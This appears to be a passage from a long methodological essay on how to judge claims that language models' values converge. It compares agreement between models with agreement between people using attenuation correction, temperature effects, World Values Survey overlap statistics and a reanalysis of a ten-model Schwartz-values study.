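For a claim about where models' values came from, the fair baseline seems to be the agreement between group averages, because a model trained on many people's writing should resemble their pooled view more than any one person's. Suppose individuals in a population correlate with each other at 0.2 on average, and two developers' models each reproduce the mean profile of a different thousand people from it. The models would correlate at 0.996 even if that population were their only link. A correlation of 0.9 would then be lower than expected, and the models' differences would need explaining.

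The argument weakens if models only loosely resemble averages. The GPT-5 result is one reason to doubt the resemblance, since a faithful average of thousands of people would be equivalent to far more than two. Tuning also moves models away from what their training text alone would produce. Still, comparing a model with a single person would treat a regularity found in any average as specific to machines.

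For a claim about lost diversity of advice, individuals are the better comparison. A user consults one adviser at a time, and the adviser whom a model replaces might be a friend, a colleague or a doctor with their own profile. If two such people correlate at 0.2 and two models at 0.9, consulting a second model adds much less variety than consulting a second person. Users don't consult crowds, so it doesn't help them that the averages of two groups of 36 people would also have agreed at 0.9.

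Researchers who label texts with models already use this baseline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats the coding tasks of 14 studies and compares how often models agree with people and people with one another. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, human–human agreement averaged 0.61 on a chance-corrected scale, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all the models but the oldest. On the other seven, human–human agreement averaged 0.28, and those models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. One would expect this higher agreement from a system that seldom gives a minority answer.

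A baseline of two random individuals may exaggerate the variety of views people get, however. People ask friends and relatives, who tend to think as they do, so the relevant human correlation is probably higher than the one between strangers. Chatbots also partly replace reference books and search results, which already pool many people's views. On the other hand, many users ask the same model, and for them the relevant figure is how closely its answers to different users agree. This is the counterpart of asking one person twice, and it will usually be higher than the agreement between models from two developers.

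An actual comparison with groups can also weaken a claim of convergence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees with 68 items about organisational change, engagement at work and job performance. They had 37 models answer as 100 of these employees, using profiles that listed each person's age, education, role and similar details. A combined score from 0 to 1 measured how closely one set of answers matched another on features including answer frequencies, correlations between items and differences between demographic groups.

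Pairs of models scored 0.73 against each other on average, and the median model scored 0.71 against the employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call this homogeneity and conclude that pooling models from different developers adds little diversity. But 53 of the employees scored 0.83 against the other 210. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), offers a closer match in size but uses a slightly revised score. In it, samples of 100 other employees averaged 0.79 against the original 100. The 37 models were therefore not unusually alike by the standard of two groups of people. The study has no equivalent figure for two individuals because the score describes whole samples.

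### People do not always agree with themselves

People don't always answer the same question the same way, and any comparison with them has to allow for this. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on a personality questionnaire that contained three pairs of identically worded items. The models used demographic profiles to answer as the people in the sample. People gave the same answer to both copies of an item about 73 percent of the time. The models ranged from 54 percent for Qwen3.8-27B to 99 percent for Gemma 4 31B, and seven of the nine were more consistent than people.

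Giving the same answer twice doesn't prove that a model has a coherent outlook. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to duplicate items about 93 percent of the time, but it endorsed both a characteristic and its opposite on 21 percent of the checks, compared with about 8 percent for people.

The human figure of 73 percent is a kind of ceiling on agreement between people. If each answer is a fresh draw from a person's own probabilities, two people with the same probabilities on every item will agree with each other only as often as each agrees with themselves. On items like these, they would match about 73 percent of the time, while two copies of Gemma would match about 99 percent. Part of any gap between human and model agreement may therefore come from models answering more consistently.

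### Correcting for attenuation

Inconsistency lowers correlations in a predictable way, which statisticians call attenuation. Treat each observed score as a stable part plus random error. The errors of two people are unrelated, so they add nothing to what the two profiles have in common, but they do add to the spread of each profile, and the correlation falls. Self-agreement, measured as the correlation between a person's first and second answers, is the share of the spread that is stable. If two respondents have self-agreement $s_1$ and $s_2$, the correlation between their stable parts is

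$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{s_1 s_2}}.$$

If two people correlate at 0.30 and each has a self-agreement of 0.70, the corrected value is 0.30/0.70 = 0.43.

When only one of two measures is noisy, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the noisy measure's self-agreement, or reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a self-agreement of 0.40, which cannot correlate above 0.63 even with a perfectly measured outcome. By the same rule, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that if human ratings have a reliability of 0.8, a model's estimates cannot correlate with them above 0.89. A model that reaches 0.85 with such ratings is therefore close to the limit.

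The correction also changes the equivalent crowd size. Two people who correlate at 0.2, each with a self-agreement of 0.70, have a corrected correlation of 0.29. For two perfectly consistent models that correlate at 0.9, the equivalent crowd falls from 36 people to about 23, because the correction removes the effect of people's inconsistency.

Correction also lets researchers compare people with models whose answers have been pooled, as Mazeika's group did with its twenty answers per pair. The Spearman–Brown formula works for repeated answers too, and twenty answers from a person with a self-agreement of 0.70 would have a reliability of 0.98. If two such people's single answers correlate at 0.30, their pooled answers would correlate at about 0.42, so the corrected figure is the one to compare with the models'. Asking people the same question twenty times would not produce this figure, because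 they would remember their earlier answers.

In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models appeared to exaggerate the links between psychological characteristics, but the exaggeration nearly vanished once the researchers applied the correction to the human data. On 16 of 18 scales, items meant to measure the same characteristic correlated more strongly in the models' answers than in people's, as would be expected if people's answers are noisier.

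The corrected correlation depends on the estimate of self-agreement. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that human retest figures are lower bounds on reliability because people sometimes change their minds between surveys. Its human comparisons include one over ten days and another over two years. If the 0.70 in the example came from a two-year gap and same-day self-agreement was really 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.35, not 0.43. Duplicate items within one questionnaire can instead overstate self-agreement, because a respondent may remember the first answer and repeat it.

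Whether to correct for inconsistency in people's answers depends on the claim. A friend whose answer might change from one day to the next adds variety to the advice people receive, so the uncorrected 0.30 is right for a claim about diversity of advice. But that inconsistency isn't evidence of what the friend values, so a claim that models' values are more alike than people's needs the corrected 0.43.

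Human inconsistency also affects how well a model can match a particular person. Across 68 questions from a large American panel, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that people matched their own earlier answers 82 percent of the time, while a model predicted their answers correctly 76 percent of the time. The model tended to do worse on questions that people answered least consistently. Measured against people's own consistency, the model fell 6 points short, compared with 24 points when measured against perfect accuracy.

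### Narrow answers look like agreement

Models also tend to use less of the answer scale than people do, which can raise measured agreement even without shared opinions. In the first Lithuanian audit, the standard deviation of a respondent's answers across items averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for the employees. The models chose the end points of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often.

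Chidichimo's group found the same in a British survey, where every model left out answer options that people used. On an eleven-point immigration item, people used all eleven positions, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measures this effect with the effective number of options, which is lower when answers bunch together. Across four datasets of human answers, the median ratio of the models' effective number to the human one ranged from 0.49 to 0.85.

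A narrower spread of answers raises agreement. Suppose people's answers to a five-point item split 10/20/40/20/10. Two people then choose the same option 26 percent of the time. If models answer 0/25/50/25/0, which has the same average, two of them match 37.5 percent of the time. Distances between profiles also shrink. If each model's centred profile is a human one scaled down from a spread of 1.19 to 0.79, two models will be about a third closer together than two people whose profiles are equally correlated. Profile correlation avoids this problem because it ignores spread. All these studies asked models to answer as particular people, and a model answering without that instruction might use the scale differently.

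### Temperature, wording and option order

A model's self-agreement depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how the program chooses an answer from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. At temperature 1, the program draws an answer using those probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature $T$ above 0, it first raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so lower temperatures favour the more likely answers. At temperature 0, it always returns the most likely answer.

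A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent on a yes-or-no question repeats its answer 52 percent of the time at temperature 1, as often as two people from a 60/40 population agree. The rate rises to about 57 percent at temperature 0.5 and 100 percent at temperature 0. A second model with the same probabilities agrees with the first at the same rates. Temperature 0 can also make similar models appear to disagree completely. If the second model instead gives "yes" a probability of 40 percent, the two agree 48 percent of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0.

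Some researchers therefore avoid deterministic answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) runs each model four times in each language at the provider's default temperature, because a deterministic model would return essentially the same answer every time. Twenty runs of a questionnaire at temperature 0 would amount to about one observation.

Even at ordinary settings, many models answer more consistently than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models play the same 30 employees and answer twenty times as each, in most cases requesting a temperature of 0.7. Self-agreement, on a scale comparable to a correlation, ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded the published human reference of 0.78.

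Those runs used an identical prompt each time, but changing the prompt may move a model's answers more than drawing a new answer does. When the same audit switched the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English, models' average answers to an item moved by 0.26 points on the scale, compared with 0.05 between two runs in the same language. For such a model, a self-agreement of 0.9 on a repeated prompt overstates how stable its answers are across prompts. Rewording within one language had little effect in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, however. On yes/no questions about values, eight of its nine models always gave matching answers to equivalent wordings, while Llama 4 Scout did so about 90 percent of the time and people about 85 percent.

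Option order can produce agreement that has nothing to do with content. Two models that always pick the first option listed will agree perfectly if they see the options in the same order, and only at chance level if each sees its own random order. People show order effects too. In a 2024 American election survey, reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share choosing one category by 4.4 percentage points. The same change lowered it by 10.6 points for Mistral Small and 0.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika's group did, reduces the problem.

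A researcher can treat the model and the human sides alike by matching the way each figure was produced:

| How the models answered | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|
| One answer each, drawn at temperature 1 | Two people who each answer once |
| The likeliest answer, at temperature 0 | The most common answers in two groups of people |
| An average over many draws, wordings and option orders | Two people, corrected for attenuation, or the means of two groups |

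For averaged answers, the corrected figures for individuals are a suitable baseline for testing whether models' values are more alike than people's, while group means are suitable for testing whether those values simply reflect the pooled human view. Either way, agreement between two models is easier to interpret alongside each model's agreement with itself under the same changes of wording and order. Two developers' models that agree with each other 85 percent of the time are almost indistinguishable if each agrees with itself 86 percent of the time, but they differ consistently if each agrees with itself 99 percent of the time.

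## How far people agree within and across countries

Survey researchers have collected decades of evidence on how far people agree with one another. This evidence is relevant to the obvious objection that reports of model convergence are unsurprising because people already agree on most survey questions.

### How much the answers of two groups overlap

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argue that psychologists report differences between groups so habitually that they overlook how similar the groups are. They took the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, with 86,272 people in 60 countries, and compared groups on 22 variables. Ten were Schwartz's values, each measured with one item. The others included trust in strangers, left–right political position, and how justifiable people find domestic violence and a set of sexual and personal matters such as abortion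 and homosexuality.

Their measure, the percentage of common responses (PCR), is the overlap between the answer distributions of two groups. It is 100 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Hanel and colleagues derive it from Cohen's $d$, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, then

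$$\text{PCR} = 200 \times \Phi(-|d|/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $x$. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations gives a PCR of 92, and a gap of 0.5 gives 80. Even a gap of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, gives 69. Survey answers don't follow bell curves exactly, but a version of the measure without that assumption differed by only about 2 points on average.

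The PCR alone can mislead, because two groups with very narrow distributions may barely overlap even when their averages are close. Hanel and colleagues therefore also report the gap between the two medians as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

| Groups compared | Average PCR | Average gap between medians | Lowest PCR, and the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 countries | 84 | 14% of the scale | 6, sexual morality |
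| 7 religious denominations | 91 | 5% | 66, domestic violence |
| 9 levels of education | 96 | 2% | 74, sexual morality |
| 10 income groups | 96 | 4% | 79, left–right position |
| 10 age groups | 96 | 4% | 65, stimulation |
| Women and men | 97 | 3% | 90, stimulation |

Countries differ more than the other groups, but their answers still overlap by more than four fifths on average. A second analysis of 54,082 people in 29 European countries gave similar results. The lowest percentage of common responses (PCR) was 6, between the countries at the extremes on sexual morality. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means always justifiable, Pakistanis averaged 1.63 and the Dutch 6.69, with Swedes close to the Dutch. The next lowest PCR was 28, between Rwanda and Sweden on domestic violence, although the average answer in both countries was on the unjustifiable side.

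Hanel and colleagues count two groups as more different than similar only if the PCR is below 50 and the medians are more than half the scale apart. Only 274 of their 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, all of them between countries. That count makes people look more alike than they are, because a PCR of 50 corresponds to a gap of 1.35 standard deviations, far more than is conventionally considered large. The average PCRs are more informative, but they are probably a little high too, because single items are noisy and noise widens both distributions, which increases their overlap. The average gap between countries was 0.39 standard deviations. If 40 percent of the variance in people's answers were noise, the gap without it would be 0.50 and the PCR would be 80 rather than 84.

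Two countries can also lean the same way even when their answers overlap little. On trust in science, India and Libya had a PCR of only 42, but the median score was 6.33 out of 10 in India and 9.67 in Libya. The average score was above the midpoint in all 60 countries. A model that expressed trust in science would therefore agree with the average view in every country surveyed, though its exact score might be typical in some and rare in others.

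In a separate experiment, Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of two simulated groups and asked how similar the groups were. When the true overlap was 80 percent, people who saw bar charts of the averages guessed 65 percent, and people who saw two overlapping curves guessed 78 percent. Bar charts of averages are common in psychology journals, so their readers may well underestimate how similar human groups are, and then find similarity among models more remarkable than it is.

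### From overlap between countries to agreement between people

The PCR compares distributions of answers, so it can be high even when individuals disagree. Two countries that both split 50/50 on a yes/no item have a PCR of 100, but two people picked at random from them agree only half the time.

The example can be made less extreme. Suppose country A splits 80/20 on an item and country B splits 60/40. For a yes/no item, the overlap is the smaller "yes" share plus the smaller "no" share, here 60 + 20 = 80 percent. Two people from A agree with probability 0.68, the sum of the squared shares, and two people from B with probability 0.52. For one person from each country, the probability is

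$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56.$$

A person from country B agrees with a random person from country A more often (0.56) than with a random person from B (0.52), because people in A give the majority answer more consistently.

Most of the disagreement between people from different countries also exists within countries. Averaged over the two countries, compatriots agree with probability 0.60, only 4 percentage points more than people from different countries. On any yes/no item, this difference is the square of the gap between the two countries' "yes" shares, so a gap of 10 points lowers agreement by 1 point, a gap of 20 by 4, and a gap of 50 by 25.

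On longer scales, individuals agree even less. If answers to a ten-point item roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, two people from the same country choose the same point about 14 percent of the time. Two countries with that distribution would still have a PCR of 100.

### Where countries have moved apart

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tests whether countries' values are becoming more alike, using all seven waves of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022. The data cover 406,185 people in 76 countries and the 40 value items that appear in every wave. Jackson and Medvedev rescaled each item from 0 to 1, computed each country's average in each wave, and measured the spread of these averages.

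The spread grew over time on 27 of the 40 items. It grew most on how justifiable people find homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first wave and the last, it rose by 141 percent for homosexuality and 42 percent for obedience. Most of the growth came before the fifth wave, and the spread on these items then levelled off. The spread grew largely because high-income Western countries became more tolerant while opinion in Asia and Africa changed little.

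Different countries took part in different waves, which could produce such a trend even if nobody's opinions changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with the same 33 countries in each decade, all of which had data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Countries were further from the global median in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, and the two later decades did not differ significantly.

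National figures from Jackson and Medvedev show how much overlap and individual agreement can differ. Respondents were asked which qualities are important for children to learn, and the percentages are the shares who mentioned each quality. The last four columns are calculated from those shares.

| Quality and countries | Share who mentioned it | Overlap | Two people in the first country | Two people in the second country | One from each |
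|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience, Australia and Pakistan, first survey | 39% and 32% | 93% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Obedience, Australia and Pakistan, latest survey | 18% and 49% | 69% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Responsibility, Hong Kong and Canada, 2000 | 19% and 53% | 66% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Responsibility, Hong Kong and Canada, about 2021 | 52% and 47% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The overlap between Australian and Pakistani answers on obedience fell by 24 points, but an Australian and a Pakistani chosen at random agree nearly as often as before. Agreement among Australians changed more, and they now agree with one another much more often. On responsibility, answers in Hong Kong and Canada became almost identical, which would count as convergence in a comparison of countries. Yet a person from Hong Kong and a Canadian still agree only half the time, and two people from Hong Kong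 agree less often than they did in 2000.

Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries over the whole survey, as it rose in some and fell in others. They also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to be further from the global median. Their examples include Sweden and Norway, where consensus has formed around tolerance of divorce and abortion, and China and Ghana, where it has formed around other values. South Africa and India are more divided, and their averages are closer to the rest of the world's.

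Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern, since a country's average can be near the end of a scale only if nearly everyone answers near that end. Even so, a group's members can agree with one another and be unusual compared with other groups.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Another way to compare countries with individuals is to measure the share of all variation in people's answers that lies between countries, called the intraclass correlation. It is 0 when every country has the same average answer, and 1 when everyone within each country gives the same answer but countries differ.

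Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how far value priorities vary across countries and how far individuals within a country share them. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values, so that no single questionnaire could decide the result:

| Questionnaire | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
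| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

They found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere largely agreed that values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence (roughly, running one's own life, being close to others and being good at what one does) were highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a "shared meaning system", the set of common values that a culture is said to consist of.

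Fischer and Schwartz also tested two ways the similarity could be an illusion. People may rate themselves against those around them, so an obedient person in a very obedient country reports only average obedience and the national difference disappears. Countries may also differ in how readily people use the high end of a scale. Their analyses ruled out both explanations.

The broad ranking of values also seems to form early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* tested 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries, including Bulgaria and New Zealand, and found much the same ranking as in adults.

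*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* estimated the influence of culture on values, using language groups in place of countries. Among 144,857 workers in 31 major language groups, language group explained between 7 and 17 percent of the variation in each value. No particular percentage marks the point at which culture determines something, so the study used personality as a benchmark, because few people would say that culture determines personality. Language group explained between 3 and 12 percent of the variation in personality, and the shares for values were not significantly larger.

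The World Values Survey gives a similar figure. Hanel and colleagues found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations between countries, which corresponds to a between-country share of about 11 percent of the variance if country averages follow a bell curve.

Such shares have a surprising consequence for two people from different countries. Take one person, a random compatriot and a random foreigner, and ask which of the two is closer to the first person on a given value. If the between-country share is $s$ and all the distributions are bell curves, the compatriot is closer with probability

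$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{s}{\sqrt{3-2s}}.$$

| Share of variation between groups | Extra distance to a foreigner, on average | How often the compatriot is closer |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4% | 51% |
| 17% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 41% | 62% |

Researchers find that so little of the variation in values lies between countries that knowing two people are from the same country barely helps predict whether they will score similarly on a single value.

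A between-group share of 7 to 17 percent means that 83 to 93 percent of the variation lies among people in the same group, so a small share does not show that people agree. Countries resemble one another partly because each contains people with widely differing priorities.

Combining related survey items into one score increases the share of variation that lies between countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued in 2010 that differences between nations dwarf those within them, and their well-known map places whole countries by such combined scores. Suppose the country share is 10 percent on each of ten related items, a country's departure from the world average is the same on all ten, and one person's departures from the country's average correlate at 0.3 from item to item. The country share of the combined score is then about 23 percent, which leaves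 most of the variation within countries. The country share is larger still for items such as those on sexual morality.

Schwartz later replied to such findings that culture need not consist of values that individuals share. For example, a country's schools may reward obedience and its laws may favour the old, even though its citizens' own priorities vary as widely as anywhere else. On this view, low agreement among compatriots doesn't show that a country has no distinct culture, and national averages can still be informative about it. Similarly, a model that is claimed to have absorbed an American outlook might closely resemble the average American, and so reflect something real about American culture, without resembling most individual Americans.

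### How little people share a whole set of beliefs

People expect to differ on the topics in values questionnaires, but one might expect them to agree much more about common sense. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) tested this with 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as obvious. The claims came from volunteers, news articles, political campaign emails, well-known sayings, and databases that AI researchers had built to teach computers common sense.

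The researchers recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 50 randomly chosen claims and answered whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. On average, about 23 people rated each claim.

Whiting and Watts gave each claim two scores, consensus and awareness. Consensus is $c = 2|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $p$ is the share of people who agree with the claim. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everybody answers alike. Awareness is how often people correctly predict the majority's answer. A claim's overall score, which they call commonsensicality, is the square root of consensus times awareness, so it is high only when both are high.

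A claim's consensus $c$ determines its pairwise agreement, the probability that two random people give the same answer, which is $(1 + c^2)/2$. When 89 percent of raters agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, the consensus was 0.78 and the pairwise agreement was 80 percent. Only 12 of 21 raters (57 percent) agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14 and a pairwise agreement of about 50 percent, roughly what coin tosses would give.

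Plain factual claims about the physical world scored highest. *Common sense is not actually very common*, a press account, gives "triangles have three sides" as an example and contrasts it with abstract claims such as "perception is the only source of knowledge". It reports that about 44 percent of the claims passed a 75 percent threshold, and 6.6 percent passed the strictest test, which required everyone to agree. The account describes the threshold as a share of respondents, though it may instead have applied to the commonsensicality score. Either way, more than half the claims fell short, even though somebody had thought each one self-evident.

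These figures are rough because each claim had so few raters. If 95 percent of people accept a claim, 23 random raters will be unanimous only 31 percent of the time, so the strictest test will miss many claims that nearly everybody believes. The 57 percent for the saying about success has a standard error of about 11 points. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026), which used the same human data to score models, estimates the reliability of the claims' human scores at 0.60, so some of the difference between claims is due to chance.

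Whiting and Watts then asked how many people share how many beliefs at once. They looked for groups in which everybody gave the same response to every claim in some set. Each response combined a person's own view with their prediction about others, so people had to match on both. Nobody had rated all the claims, so the researchers trained a statistical model to fill in the missing responses and searched for groups using 50 of the claims. According to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Ruomeng Liu's reading-group slides on the paper, about 8 percent of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half.

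Whiting concluded, in an interview with Penn Today, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own". The result is less dramatic for pairs of people than it sounds, because people can agree on most individual claims and still share very few large sets of them. Suppose 50 claims each split 80/20 and answers to different claims are unrelated, as in the ten-item example used for kappa. Two people would agree on 68 percent of the claims on average, but only about 7 percent of people would give the majority answer to every claim in a given set of 12, and 0.4 percent to every claim in a set of 25. These are close to the figures in Liu's slides. The example is not an estimate of how the real claims split, because they did not all split 80/20 and matching on predictions as well as opinions was harder.

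The study provides little evidence about agreement across countries, because its participants came from one online labour market and rated claims in English. Within that group, age, gender, income and political leaning made little difference to a person's score, while social perceptiveness, the ability to tell what others are thinking, made more difference. The small demographic differences fit the high overlap that Hanel and colleagues found between men and women and between income groups. Two demographic groups can have nearly the same distribution of answers even when people within each group disagree.

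Models might also differ most from people in how often they agree on whole sets of claims. In the same example, two random people would agree on all the claims in any set of 12 about 1 percent of the time, while two models that always gave the majority answer would agree every time. On a single claim the gap is smaller, at 68 percent for the people and 100 percent for the models.

### Where the premise holds

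People already agree on most survey questions when they are compared as groups. Two countries' answers overlap by more than four fifths on the average variable, and people in many countries rank their values in a similar order. Findings that models value benevolence above power, or that their average answers resemble those of most countries, are therefore what we would expect.

The reply fails for individuals on contested items, where two people often disagree even if their countries' answers overlap closely. It also fails for countries on sexual morality and, to a lesser extent, domestic violence, where a baseline from one country could be badly wrong for another. None of the studies averaged pairwise agreement over a full questionnaire, so they don't show how often two people agree on a typical survey item. But if models from different developers nearly always give the same answer to items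 that divide people, the similarity of human groups can't explain it alone. One possible explanation is that each model tends to give the majority answer.

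## Studies that put the same fixed questions to models and people

If models converge because each tends to give the majority answer, their shared answers should also be the answers most people give. Checking this requires asking models and people the same questions. Huang and colleagues did so with the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and VALACT-15K, a collection of everyday dilemmas.

### Ten models and 47 Americans

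The dilemmas come from 3,000 Reddit posts from 2020 to 2025 in which people asked for advice, 600 each on work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. The researchers left out posts that seemed too straightforward. For each of the 3,000 posts, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers divided these twenty actions into five questions, each a choice among four values, for a total of 15,000 questions.

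In one example, a separated parent objects that a former partner is taking their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. One option is to insist on being consulted about all such plans, which presumably stands for power. Another is to remind the former partner of the family's traditions. Two experts asked to pick the action that matched a named value were right 91 percent of the time on 50 sampled questions, so the link between actions and values seems clear enough to readers.

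Huang's group tested five American models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five Chinese ones (Qwen-2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5). They set the temperature at or near 0 and averaged the results over five wordings of the instructions. Nine models answered all 15,000 questions, but Grok 4 answered only a random tenth of them because it was slow and expensive to run.

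For the human side, they recruited 55 people who were born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. Each person filled in the values questionnaire and then answered about 107 dilemmas. A respondent's score for a value is the share of dilemmas on which they chose it, minus the 10 percent that random choice would give. The ten scores form a profile, and the researchers correlated the profiles:

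| Profiles compared | Questionnaire | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | Above 0.85, except that Gemini averages 0.70 with the others | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Two people | −0.79 to 0.98 across both instruments | −0.79 to 0.98 across both instruments |
| Average of the people and average of the models | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Average of the people and published human averages | 0.79 | Not available |

Huang and colleagues conclude that current training methods give models a "strikingly homogenized, culture-insensitive moral profile". To check whether this result depended on English, they also gave the models a Chinese translation of the questionnaire. Each model's answers in the two languages correlated at 0.95 or more.

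The human results on the questionnaire weaken the conclusion. The American participants' average correlated at 0.91 with the models' average but only at 0.79 with the averages that Schwartz and a co-author had published from a study of 49 cultural groups. The comparison is rough, because the published study used a revised questionnaire and a correlation over ten values is imprecise. But a correlation of 0.85 between two models looks less remarkable beside the 0.79 between two sets of people, and Gemini's 0.70 is below that human figure.

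Scores on the questionnaire and the dilemmas correlated at only about 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models, so agreement on one is a poor guide to agreement on the other. The contrast between models and people was more striking on the dilemmas.

### Sampling error in the human profiles

A person's profile on the dilemmas is based on about 107 answers, while most models' profiles are based on 15,000. The average share per value is 10 percent. A share of that size has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/107}$, or 2.9 percentage points, when estimated from 107 answers, and 0.24 points when estimated from 15,000.

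Huang and colleagues calculated how many dilemmas each person needed to answer. Each value appears in four questions out of ten, so a person who answers 107 questions sees it about 43 times. That is enough to estimate, to within 15 percentage points in the worst case, how often the person chooses the value when it is on offer. But people choose the average value only 25 percent of the time when it is on offer, and even the 13-point margin that applies at that rate can make it hard to distinguish one value from another.

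The effect on correlations follows from the attenuation formula. Suppose two respondents have identical preferences, so that only sampling error separates their profiles. Their expected correlation depends on how widely their true shares vary across the ten values:

| Standard deviation of the true shares | Two people, 107 answers each | Two models, 15,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.52 | 0.99 |
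| 5 points | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 points | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Two people who agreed completely would therefore be unlikely to reach the models' 0.99. The gap may be even wider because the researchers sampled the questions for people at random. The description suggests that different people received different dilemmas. If so, their scores also depend on which dilemmas they got, whereas nearly all the models answered the same ones.

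The human range also looks wide because it covers 1,081 pairs of people, compared with 45 pairs among the ten models, and a range reflects only the most and least similar pairs. Even if all 47 people had the same preferences, the lowest few of their correlations would probably fall below zero. A correlation of −0.79 is harder to explain by noise unless the true shares hardly vary, so some participants probably had opposed priorities. The researchers give a number only for the range and plot the rest, but the typical correlation between two people would be more informative.

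A fairer test would draw 107 questions at random for each model and correlate the resulting profiles. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, two models with identical preferences would correlate at about 0.75, and the human figures could be compared with that. The test needs no new data, since Huang and colleagues have published their raw results.

### What the match between the averages implies

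The human average and the model average correlate at 0.99. The ten models barely differ from one another, so each must be nearly as close to the human average as their own average is. Any two profiles that each correlate at 0.99 with a third must correlate with each other at $2 \times 0.99^2 - 1$, or about 0.96, at the least. The models' shared resemblance to the average American in the sample therefore leaves very little of their agreement to explain.

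One would expect this result from models that had absorbed a pooled human view. It does not support the idea that models share a ranking of values that people lack. It also does not show where the resemblance came from. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit posts are common in training data, so some models may have seen the original discussions.

The 0.99 also implies something about the people. The average of 47 people cannot be expected to correlate with anything above the square root of its own reliability, so that reliability must be about 0.98. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards then gives the correlation between two individuals:

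$$r = \frac{0.98}{47 - 46 \times 0.98} \approx 0.51.$$

The match between the averages suggests that two typical participants ranked the values in a moderately similar way, even with so few answers each, although the range from −0.79 to 0.98 makes people seem to have little in common. Luck in the sample could raise the correlation between the averages slightly, so a typical human correlation of 0.3 is still possible, but 0.1 is unlikely.

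If two people correlate at 0.51, two models that correlate at 0.99 agree as closely as the averages of two groups of about 95 people. Human sampling error explains some of the gap between people and models. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, the corrected human correlation is 0.68, and the equivalent groups shrink to about 47 people each. These sizes are sensitive to rounding, since a model correlation of 0.995 would double them. Under any of these assumptions, though, the models agree much more than two individuals do, and about as much as the averages of two crowds. Even without the correction, the averages of two groups of 47 participants should correlate at about 0.98.

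Correlation doesn't measure how extreme a profile is, and the models and people differ in this respect. When Huang's group compressed the ten scores into two dimensions, people spread over a broad region while the models formed two tight clusters, one for relationships and ethics and the other for everything else. The researchers attribute the separation mainly to the models' higher scores, since the order of the values is almost the same. Models that usually picked the most popular option would produce such a pattern. For example, if people chose the benevolent action 50 percent of the time when it was offered and models chose it 90 percent of the time, benevolence would rank high for both but score much higher for the models.

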